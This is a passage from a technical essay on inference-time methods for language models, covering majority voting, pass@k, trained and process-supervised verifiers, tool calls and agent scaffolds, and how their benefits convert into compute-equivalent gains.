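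Models often gave long answers despite the request. Across 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, 43 percent of the requested answers on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens, and about 63 percent of those long answers contained reasoning. Alibaba's flagship Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave long answers to 79 percent of a set of competition math problems. On those problems, "Let's think step by step" raised its score by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones, so the instruction had become nearly redundant even though reasoning still helped.

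For smaller models the difference is far greater. Ministral 3 8B, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral with 8.9 billion parameters, solved 24 percent of GSM8K with forced answers and 94 percent with chain of thought. PaLM-8B, which is about the same size, had gained nothing from the technique. Ariel and colleagues tested eight series of models, each in several sizes, and found that the older claim that chain of thought hurts the smallest models rarely holds now. Training methods have changed in many ways since PaLM, and the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

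These results also allow a rough update of the compute-equivalent gain. Mistral Large 3, from the same family, uses 41 billion parameters per token, 4.6 times as many as the 8.9-billion model, but solved only 56 percent of GSM8K with forced answers. If Mistral trained both models on the same amount of text, chain of thought was worth more than a 4.6-fold increase in training compute, though the models also differ in architecture.

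The 2022 PaLM results compare reasoning with almost no reasoning, while the 2025 Wharton results measure what an instruction to reason adds to models that may already be reasoning. Wei and colleagues' plain prompt contained examples with bare answers, and such examples largely stop a model from reasoning on its own. When Ariel and colleagues put five of them before a request for the answer, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 44 to 4 percent.

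A forced answer isn't a perfect baseline either, because starting a model's reply can change its performance in other ways. One Qwen model rarely reasoned when asked for a bare answer, yet it solved 51 percent of the competition problems when Ariel and colleagues began its reply and 36 percent when they only asked. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so their baseline score for any compute-equivalent gain depends on how the evaluator gets a direct answer.

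## Sampling many answers and taking a vote

One mistake in a chain of thought usually ruins the answer, but a model that tries the same problem again may not repeat it. Majority voting exploits this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the version that became standard, which has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason in steps.
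2. Generate many solutions to the same problem, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest one.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution, ignore the reasoning, and submit the most common answer.

In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When PaLM-540B always chose the most likely next token, it calculated 60 − 20 = 40 and did not subtract the last 15 miles. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, and both got the correct answer of 25 miles. Voting works when correct solutions agree like this and wrong ones give many different answers.

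The answers also have to be short enough to match exactly. Numbers and multiple-choice letters work well, but two good essays or two correct programs are almost never identical.

### Where the vote ends up

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong.

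*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the chance of n votes failing to pick the model's likeliest answer is at most exp(−nδ²/2), apart from a constant factor, where δ is the difference in probability between the two likeliest answers. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws can stray from its expected value. The vote needs few samples when one answer is far ahead, but halving the gap requires about four times as many for the same bound.

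Pass@k measures something different: the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two equally common kinds of problem. On straightforward problems, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.40 and its most common wrong answer with probability 0.15. On misleading problems, the right answer has probability 0.30 and one wrong answer has 0.45. If the remaining wrong answers are all different, the scores are roughly:

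| Samples per problem | Majority vote | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 57% | 98% |
| 40 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 52% | over 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 100% |

With unlimited samples, voting gets every straightforward problem right and every misleading problem wrong. It does slightly better with ten samples, because the right answer still wins on some misleading problems by luck. Pass@k goes to 100 percent with unlimited samples, because the model has some chance of solving every problem, but voting picks the right answer for only half of them. Finding the right answer among the samples is called the selection problem.

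Pass@k is the score a system would get with a perfect checker to pick from its k answers. Good tests can come close to a perfect checker for code, as can computer verification for formal proofs. A system solving a word problem usually can't check its answers this way, because only the examiner has the answer key. Pass@k also rewards guessing. Choosing at random among four options gives a pass@10 of 94 percent.

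The pass@k for a whole test is the average of the pass@k values for its problems. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that putting the average p into the formula gives too high a score. If p is 0.69 for half the problems and 0.01 for the rest, the average is 0.35, and the formula gives 99 percent for ten samples. The true figure is 55 percent, because ten samples rarely solve a hard problem.

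In practice, researchers don't know p. They generate N samples, count the C correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the N include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

### From 40 samples to 10,000

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, this raised PaLM-540B's score from 56.5 percent with a single chain of thought to 74.4 percent. LaMDA rose from 17.1 to 27.7 percent, while the smaller UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. A weak model gains less from voting because the right answer is seldom its most common one.

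More elaborate ways of voting didn't help. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability PaLM-540B had assigned to the solution, adjusted for length, the model scored 74.1 percent. It had assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions, so the weights made little difference. They also gave LaMDA the same worked examples in 40 different orders and took a vote among the 40 answers, which scored 19.2 percent, compared with 27.7 percent from ordinary sampling. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples, and they suggested starting with five or ten. The answer was also right more often when more of the samples agreed.

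In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples for each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They also tested three ways of choosing an answer: a plain vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. A right answer that appears once in a thousand samples raises pass@k but has no chance of winning a vote.

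For most of the models and tasks they studied, the pass@k curve roughly followed

log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^b

where a and b are both negative, so that pass@k climbs towards 100 percent ever more slowly. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. Going from one level of pass@k to a higher one therefore took about the same multiple of samples for a weak model as for a strong one.

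High pass@k scores could come from lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on GSM8K and found valid reasoning in over 90 percent. That is reassuring for this model on this test, but less so for Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million parameters, whose score on MATH rose from 0.27 percent with one sample to 57 percent with 10,000. If a model guesses the right answer once in 10,000 tries on average, it has a 63 percent chance of guessing it at least once in 10,000 samples, so some of Pythia's success was probably luck.

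Repeated sampling is much more useful when a program can check the results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 percent. An attempt counted as a fix if it passed the benchmark's tests, and a programmer with a new bug may not have such tests. The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3 percent of the problems.

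### Why Minerva's gain was 6 on one test and 1.2 million on another

Minerva, the version of PaLM with extra mathematical training, shows what can happen when one converts the benefit of voting into training compute. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, tested it in three sizes and took votes among up to 256 samples on MATH and up to 100 on GSM8K. The scores, in percent, were:

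| Test | Size | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8B | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| MATH | 62B | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| MATH | 540B | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 4.1 | 16.2 | 28.4 |
| GSM8K | 62B | 33.0 | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| GSM8K | 540B | 56.5 | 58.8 | 78.5 |

Voting added 11 to 17 points on MATH and 12 to 20 on GSM8K, so it helped about equally on both. But the compute-equivalent gains were very different. For the extra training alone, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 5 on GSM8K and 1,700 on MATH. For the extra training and voting together, the straight-line fit gave 6 on GSM8K and 1.2 million on MATH. Taken at face value, voting multiplied the gain by only 1.2 on GSM8K and by about 700 on MATH.

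Most of this difference comes from how quickly the plain PaLM scores rise with training compute. A line through them rises by about 29 points per tenfold increase in compute on GSM8K, but by only about 4 points on MATH. For the 8-billion-parameter model, voting added 12.2 points on GSM8K, equivalent to 10^(12.2/29), or about 2.6, times the compute. On MATH it added 11.3 points, equivalent to about 600 times the compute.

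The MATH estimate extends the line far beyond the data. The three PaLM models cover a 63-fold range of training compute. The figure of 1.2 million roughly matches what the line gives for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 1.2 million times that model's training compute would be about 19,000 times what Google used to train PaLM-540B.

The line probably also understates how fast PaLM's MATH scores would have risen. At 1.5 to 8.8 percent, they lie near the bottom of the scale, where an S-shaped curve is almost flat. The rise was getting steeper, from 3.4 points per tenfold increase in compute between the two smaller models to 4.7 between the two larger ones. On the easier GSM8K, PaLM had reached the steep part of the curve. If MATH scores eventually rose as steeply as GSM8K scores did, 11.3 points would be worth only 2.4 times the compute. Voting on MATH could therefore be worth anywhere from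 about 2 to 600 times the compute, depending on how steeply scores rise beyond the range these models reached.

The small GSM8K figures have a problem of their own. Fitting a line to the published scores gives the following gains for each model:

| Size | Extra training | Extra training and voting |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 62B | 5.7 | 20 |
| 540B | 1.1 | 5.2 |

No row contains both 5 and 6, so the two published figures may come from different model sizes. Within each row, voting multiplies the gain by roughly 3 to 5. That factor is a better estimate of what voting adds on GSM8K than the difference between 5 and 6.

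Comparing pairs of models avoids the fitted line. Minerva-62B with voting beat a single answer from Minerva-540B by about 10 points on both MATH and GSM8K. The larger model took about eight times as much compute to train, so the lower bound on the gain from voting is about 8. This bound is probably too high, because Minerva-540B was trained on only 26 billion tokens in the additional training, compared with 109 billion for Minerva-62B, and Lewkowycz and colleagues called the larger model highly undertrained. Still, both tests now give the same bound, and a gain of several times the training compute is far more believable than one in the hundreds.

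Minerva also often generated correct answers that voting failed to select. The 62-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on MATH was 84.5 percent, about twice its score with voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems where the vote had failed and only one sample had the right answer, and estimated that 30 percent of those samples had reached it through faulty reasoning. Even after removing such cases, they estimated that pass@256 was above 68 percent. Voting over more samples would hardly have narrowed the gap, since voting had already reached 97 percent of its final accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K.

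### A million programs and ten submissions

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a way to vote on programs. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, can write a million programs for one problem but may submit only ten. It first runs each program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminates about 99 percent of them. A second model then generates more inputs, and the system groups the remaining programs by their outputs. It submits one program from each of the ten largest groups. Correct programs tend to behave alike, so a program from a large group is more likely to be correct, much like a popular answer to a word problem.

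Davidson and colleagues used AlphaCode to estimate the gain from taking more samples. A 300-million-parameter model with a million samples per problem did better than a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so the thousandfold increase in samples had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100. If the programs were about equally long, the smaller model used about 33 times as much compute per problem as the larger one.

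This gain isn't comparable with the gains from voting on word problems. The baseline already wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of ten submissions was correct. More importantly, AlphaCode could use the example tests to filter out many incorrect programs. A correct program that appears once in 100,000 samples can pass this filter when most of the others fail, whereas a correct answer that rare would lose a vote. This is why AlphaCode could still benefit from more samples at a scale where voting on MATH had long stopped improving.

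A million attempts may also produce wrong programs that happen to pass the tests. When the AlphaCode team examined solutions that had passed an early version of their benchmark's tests, 62 percent were wrong. Adding many more tests reduced this to 4 percent.

### Combining solutions instead of counting answers

Voting discards the reasoning, although a solution with a wrong answer may contain useful steps. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) have the model read its earlier solutions and write better ones. In their main experiments, the model first writes 16 solutions. The program then picks four of them at random, shows them to the model along with the problem, and asks for an improved solution. It does this 16 times to produce the next generation. After ten rounds, the program submits one solution at random,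 without a vote or a separate checker.

They compared this with voting among the same total number of generated solutions, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba:

| Test | One sample | Majority vote | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (competition math) | 43.9 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT-25 (competition math) | 27.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level multiple choice) | 41.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

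Each math test has only 30 problems, so aggregation's lead is about one and a half problems on AIME-25 and about four on HMMT-25. On the multiple-choice test, voting did at least as well. The comparison also favors aggregation by allowing it more compute, because the model has to read four old solutions each time it writes a new one. If all the solutions are about equally long, it processes roughly five times as many tokens as for an ordinary sample. Using the extra compute for more votes would probably not have helped much, because voting levels off early.

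Aggregation seems to work mainly by spreading right answers the model has already found. On the two math tests, the chance that at least one of the group's 16 solutions was correct stayed roughly constant from round to round, while the share of correct solutions rose towards it. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore treat this chance, called pass@k, as an upper limit on what the method can achieve. A larger group has a higher limit but takes more rounds to reach it.

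Recursive self-aggregation doesn't always combine well with other enhancements. Venkatraman and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to single problems. The method then did worse on four of five tests than it had before this training. When the training included practice at combining solutions, the retrained model beat the original on four of the five.

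With recursive self-aggregation, the 4-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Position* as a case of extra inference compute closing the gap between small and large models. The comparison doesn't yield a compute-equivalent gain, because the models come from different developers and differ in much more than training compute.

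## Choosing among answers with a trained verifier

A vote can't select a right answer that turns up once in a hundred samples. A verifier can, because it scores each solution separately. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs from GPT-3 models in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems and their worked solutions. This model is the generator.
2. Have the generator write 100 new solutions to each of those problems.
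3. Mark each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the answer key.
4. Train a copy of the generator to predict the mark from the problem and the solution. This copy is the verifier.

For each test problem, the generator writes 100 solutions, the verifier estimates the probability that each is right, and the system submits the one with the highest estimate.

The generator goes through its training problems only twice. More passes kept improving its single answers but made its samples more alike, so fewer problems had a correct solution among the 100 samples. The verifier makes an estimate after every token, not just at the end. This was slower to train but worked better.

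### What the gain of 26 includes

A fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 percent of the test problems with a single answer. With a verifier of the same size choosing among its answers, it did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equated this improvement with a 30-fold increase in model size, while Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain at more than 26. The difference seems to come from rounding the smaller model's size. 175/6 is 29, but Davidson and colleagues elsewhere give 6.7 billion parameters for a GPT-3 model of this class, and 175/6.7 is 26.

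Their estimate of the one-time compute, 0.05 percent of the original training compute, counts only training on the marked solutions. Cobbe and colleagues also mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training on GSM8K text, and the generator had to write the solutions first. Including both raises the estimate to about 0.12 percent, still a tiny share. The compute used per problem matters more. The small model with its verifier uses about 200 times the compute it would need for a single answer, or roughly seven times what the 175-billion-parameter model uses to answer once.

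The baseline gives only one answer per problem, so the figure of 26 measures the combined effect of sampling and verification. For Minerva, voting alone improved GSM8K results about as much as 3 to 5 times the training compute would have, so sampling and voting would probably have produced part of the gain of 26 without a verifier.

The gain also depends on having enough training problems. With a small training set, verification was no better than plain fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues think that on small training sets the verifier memorizes the right answers before it learns to recognize correct reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer problems than the 6-billion-parameter one to outperform fine-tuning.

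### A small model passes 80 percent

In 2023, a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 81.5 percent on GSM8K with a verifier's help. Most other open models above 80 percent at the time had at least 34 billion parameters, though a 7-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size had scored 84.7. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million word problems with solutions in Python, and fine-tuned Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 models on them. They saved the real GSM8K training problems for the verifier, which learned from 48 attempts at each. At test time it chose among 48 candidates. The scores, in percent, were:

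| Generator | No verifier (one answer) | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| 350M | 65.9 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.3B | 68.2 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

The best combination beat GPT-3.5 itself, which scored 77.4 percent and had written the generator's training data.

The smallest generator with the smallest verifier narrowly beat the largest generator alone. If all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, the compute-equivalent gain is above 10. Extending a straight line through the unaided scores of the smallest and largest generators would give a gain of about 450 for the largest generator with the 1.3-billion-parameter verifier. That estimate is so high mainly because the largest generator scored only five points more than one a tenth its size.

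That shallow slope may also explain a disagreement about whether the generator or the verifier should be larger. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that their verifiers relied on fairly crude cues. Liu and colleagues found that the verifier's size mattered more. Their generators were all trained on the same synthetic problems and were already close in ability, so there was less to gain from a larger generator.

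### When more candidates make the answer worse

With the 6-billion-parameter models that Cobbe and colleagues tested, accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more candidates per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. Every verifier gives some wrong solutions high scores, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one that scores higher than all the right ones. This problem is called over-optimization.

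One remedy is to take a vote among several top-ranked solutions, which reduces the influence of a single wrong solution with an unusually high score. The best number of solutions to include was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the same effect in a mathematical model simple enough to solve. The system draws k predictions and favors those closest to what a judge prefers. If the judge's preference is close to the truth, the error keeps falling as k grows. If the preference is far from the truth, the error falls and then rises, so there is a best number of samples. On GSM8K, they found a best k when the judge was a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model with a simple prompt. The error fell almost steadily when the judge was a specialized verifier that checks each reasoning step.

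### Checking each step

Labels based only on the final answer don't show where a wrong solution went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared training a verifier on these labels, called outcome supervision, with process supervision, which trains it on a label for each step. People labeled steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first wrong one, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, because these were the most useful for training it.

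The trained verifier estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82. If one of the ten gets 0.3 instead, the score drops to 0.25.

With a generator and verifier both fine-tuned from GPT-4, a verifier trained with process supervision chose correct answers to 78.2 percent of 500 held-out MATH problems, compared with about 72 percent for one trained with outcome supervision. The gap grew as the number of candidates increased. On recent science and math exams, with 100 candidates to choose from, the process-supervised verifier scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-supervised verifier and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

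The two GPT-4 verifiers had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They trained all the small verifiers on the same solutions, labeled by the large process-supervised verifier instead of by humans, and process supervision again did better.

With outcome supervision, the small system scored about 52 percent and the large one 72 percent. Process supervision raised the small system's score by about 8 points. Davidson and colleagues based their compute-equivalent gain of about 8, or 200^(8/20), on this improvement in the small system and the 20-point gap between the two systems.

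The calculation assumes that scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but two models are too few to confirm this. It also treats the two outcome-supervised systems as if they differed only in compute, although their verifiers had different training data. At the larger scale, process supervision led by about 6 points, which the same slope converts to a factor of 5 in compute. The small verifier also depended on labels from a model with 200 times its training compute. A developer without such a model would have to pay people to label the data.

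The baseline here already includes a verifier, so the factor of 8 measures an improvement on verification. It can't simply be multiplied by 26, which comes from a different test and a different family of models.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found little difference between process and outcome supervision on grade-school math. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of labeling. In their own data, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only with more step labels.

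Steps can now be labeled using compute instead of human labor. In the Math-Shepherd method, the generator continues a solution several times from each intermediate step, and the step's label depends on how often those continuations reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used eight continuations per step when it trained a verifier this way for comparison. A wrong step can still get a good label if the generator recovers from the mistake or guesses the answer.

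### How far an imperfect verifier can go

Some verifiers only accept or reject. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right solutions with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. If the system submits one of the accepted solutions at random, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that its chance of success after N samples is

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), with a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p)

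Here a is the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, success levels off at a/s, the share of accepted solutions that are right. For a verifier that accepts 90 percent of right solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, the formula gives:

| Samples | p = 30%, perfect verifier | p = 30%, this verifier | p = 1%, perfect verifier | p = 1%, this verifier |
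|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 79% | 63% | 8.3% |

The verifier is equally accurate on both problems. On the harder one, wrong solutions outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so most of the solutions it accepts are wrong. Extra samples therefore help least on hard problems, where they are most needed. On a test as easy as GSM8K now is, an imperfect verifier may lower the score only slightly. In simulations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reported scores of 99.0 percent with a perfect verifier and 94.4 percent with one that accepted 8 percent of wrong answers and rejected 15 percent of right ones.

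Developers often use a general-purpose language model as a judge instead of training a verifier. Different judges' mistakes aren't independent. If they were, consulting several judges would remove most errors. Iyengar examined eight model judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts rather than one made almost no difference on these problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it added 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers.

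A verifier that works on one test may fail on another. Choosing answers by a combined score from many judges and reward models gave the right answer for 86 to 93 percent of the MATH problems, compared with about 81 percent using the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43 percent of the time, which was worse than using a single verdict from one judge.

Voting is a strong competitor to these methods. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write 32 solutions to each problem in the 2025 AIME competition. A single solution was right 51.9 percent of the time. Choosing the solution with the highest verifier score raised accuracy to 60.8 percent, and a plain vote raised it to 66.6 percent. The best method, which combined the scores with the vote, reached 69.1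 percent. Its lead over plain voting amounts to less than one of the competition's 30 problems.

That small improvement took only 2 percent more compute than generating the solutions alone, because the verifier had just 1.5 billion parameters and read each finished solution once, without the long reasoning before it. A verifier that reasons at length before judging needed over 50 percent more compute to check the 32 solutions than the generator had used to write them. Montgomery and colleagues found that it performed better only at large compute budgets, where additional solutions had stopped helping much.

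*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that verification didn't help, and sometimes hurt, when voting already did about as well as the pool of answers allowed. In other cases, having the verifier model answer the question itself was more accurate and used less compute than having it read the candidate answers.

### Unit tests and proof checkers

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, can pass a faulty program if no test covers its fault. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how this affects resampling on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They let models resample until a program passed the original tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models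 were more often wrong. Several weaker models couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

Resampling can therefore replace only a limited amount of training compute. If a larger model's first attempts are correct more often than a smaller model's accepted programs, the smaller model cannot match it, however many samples it draws.

Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite pattern on HumanEval. Only 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31 percent of GPT-4o's. Both findings can hold because weak models write many more wrong programs. With these pass rates, if a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and a strong one 90 percent, and all their correct programs pass, about 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's. A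 developer who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure the verifier's error rate again.

Stroebl and colleagues also added a penalty for the harm done by wrong programs. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if sampling were free, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a right one, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model at all.

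Proof checkers avoid this problem because they verify every inference in a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and accept the proof only if all of them are valid. A checker may run out of time on a correct proof, but the generator can try again. The success rate can keep rising with the number of samples as long as the generator has some chance of finding a proof. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the original question.

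Most mathematical writing isn't in a formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to help produce step labels for proofs in ordinary prose, then trained a verifier on them. The labels are better grounded, but the verifier still only predicts whether a step is right, and a generator can produce wrong steps that the verifier labels correct.

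## Tools and scaffolds

Tools give a model outside information, such as a calculator's result or the text of a web page, whereas voting and verification choose among answers the model produces by itself.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model only writes text, so a tool call is a piece of text in an agreed format. A program scans the output for that format, pauses the model, runs the tool and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues writing from there. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model is writing that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test. Before giving the percentage, the model writes a calculator call with the input 400 / 1400. The program inserts 0.29, and the model writes 29%.

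Schick and colleagues taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, when to make such calls by having it produce its own training data:

1. Show GPT-J a few handwritten examples and have it insert possible calls into ordinary web text.
2. Run all the calls.
3. Keep a call only if the call and its result together make the next words noticeably easier to predict.
4. Fine-tune GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls in place.

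The filter removes nearly everything. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

### Large gains on arithmetic, none on translation

The fine-tuned model, Toolformer, had the following scores on three sets of math word problems, in percent:

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
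| Toolformer | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9 percent of the problems and easily beat GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain above 20.

With calls disabled, Toolformer still narrowly beat GPT-3 on ASDiv, so fine-tuning alone would also get a gain of "more than 20" on that test. This is because the larger training run improved the score very little. GPT-3 scored only 6.5 points more than GPT-J, and a straight line through those two scores would give Toolformer a gain of about 4 million.

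The plain models were also tested under poor conditions. Schick and colleagues gave them instructions but no solved examples, and marked the first number in each answer unless the answer contained an equation. A model that began by working through the problem would often have failed. PaLM-62B, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, scored 61.8 percent on MAWPS when Wei and colleagues put solved examples in its prompt, without a calculator or chain of thought, well above Toolformer's 44.0. The models and the scoring differ, but the comparison suggests that the gain on MAWPS would fall below 20 against a well-prompted baseline.

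To test translation, Schick and colleagues gave Toolformer a system that translates into English and asked it questions in six other languages about English passages. Toolformer did better than GPT-J in Spanish and Vietnamese, worse in German, Chinese and Arabic, and about the same in Hindi. Letting it call the translation system helped a little in every language, but fine-tuning on the web text had made the model worse in some of them, which canceled the benefit. Davidson and colleagues therefore report no gain.

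Plain GPT-J beat GPT-3 in all six languages, because GPT-3 often failed to answer in English as instructed. Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five of the six, but that is not evidence of another gain above 20. A pair of models gives a meaningful lower bound only if the larger plain model is better than the smaller plain one.

Toolformer could search Wikipedia to answer trivia questions, but it scored 48.8 percent on TriviaQA, well below GPT-3's 65.9 percent. Schick and colleagues blame the simple search engine and the model's limit of one call. The model couldn't rephrase a failed query or look through several results.

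### WebGPT's browser and its best-of-n selection

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages for the final answer. They fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. On TriviaQA, browsing raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 58.7 to 69.5 percent with one attempt per question.

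Selecting among several answers is a separate enhancement. Nakano and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question from the browsing model and submitted the one that a reward model ranked highest. People preferred the selected answers to the model's single answers 68 percent of the time.

Neither of the published compute-equivalent gains isolates the effect of the browser. The figure of more than 13 measures the value of extra demonstrations. It comes from comparing browsing models with one another, where training on eight times as many demonstrations helped more than going from 13 to 175 billion parameters. The figure of more than 220 combines the browser with best-of-4 selection on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Plain GPT-3's share of truthful and informative answers on that test didn't rise with model size, so almost any improvement would look enormous in units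 of training compute.

### From single calls to a loop

A scaffold lets a model use tools repeatedly and respond to what it finds. The basic version, from *ReAct* (2022), alternates between reasoning and acting:

1. The scaffold gives the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far.
2. The model writes a thought, such as a plan, followed by an action, such as a search query.
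3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the output, known as an observation, to the record.
4. The model reads the observation, revises its plan if necessary and chooses the next action. The loop ends when it submits an answer or uses up its budget.

A model asked which of two bridges is older might find the first bridge's date immediately, but its search for the second might return a page about a different bridge with the same name. Toolformer would have only that page to work with, whereas a model running in a loop could search again.

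ReAct follows a single line of attack. LATS, from Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, explores many, using a search method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is a possible next action. To decide where to look next, it picks the branch s with the highest value of

V(s) + w × √(ln N(parent) / N(s))

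V(s) estimates how promising the branch is, and N counts visits. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, and the weight w determines how much the search explores. For a new branch, V combines the model's own rating with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action. When an attempt ends, the scaffold updates V for every step in that attempt. If the attempt failed, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the scaffold includes the note in later prompts.

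On HumanEval's programming tasks, each branch in LATS is a complete program. The model writes four tests, and each program's reward is the share of those tests it passes. After up to eight rounds of five programs each, LATS submits the program with the highest value. The benchmark's real tests run only after this submission.

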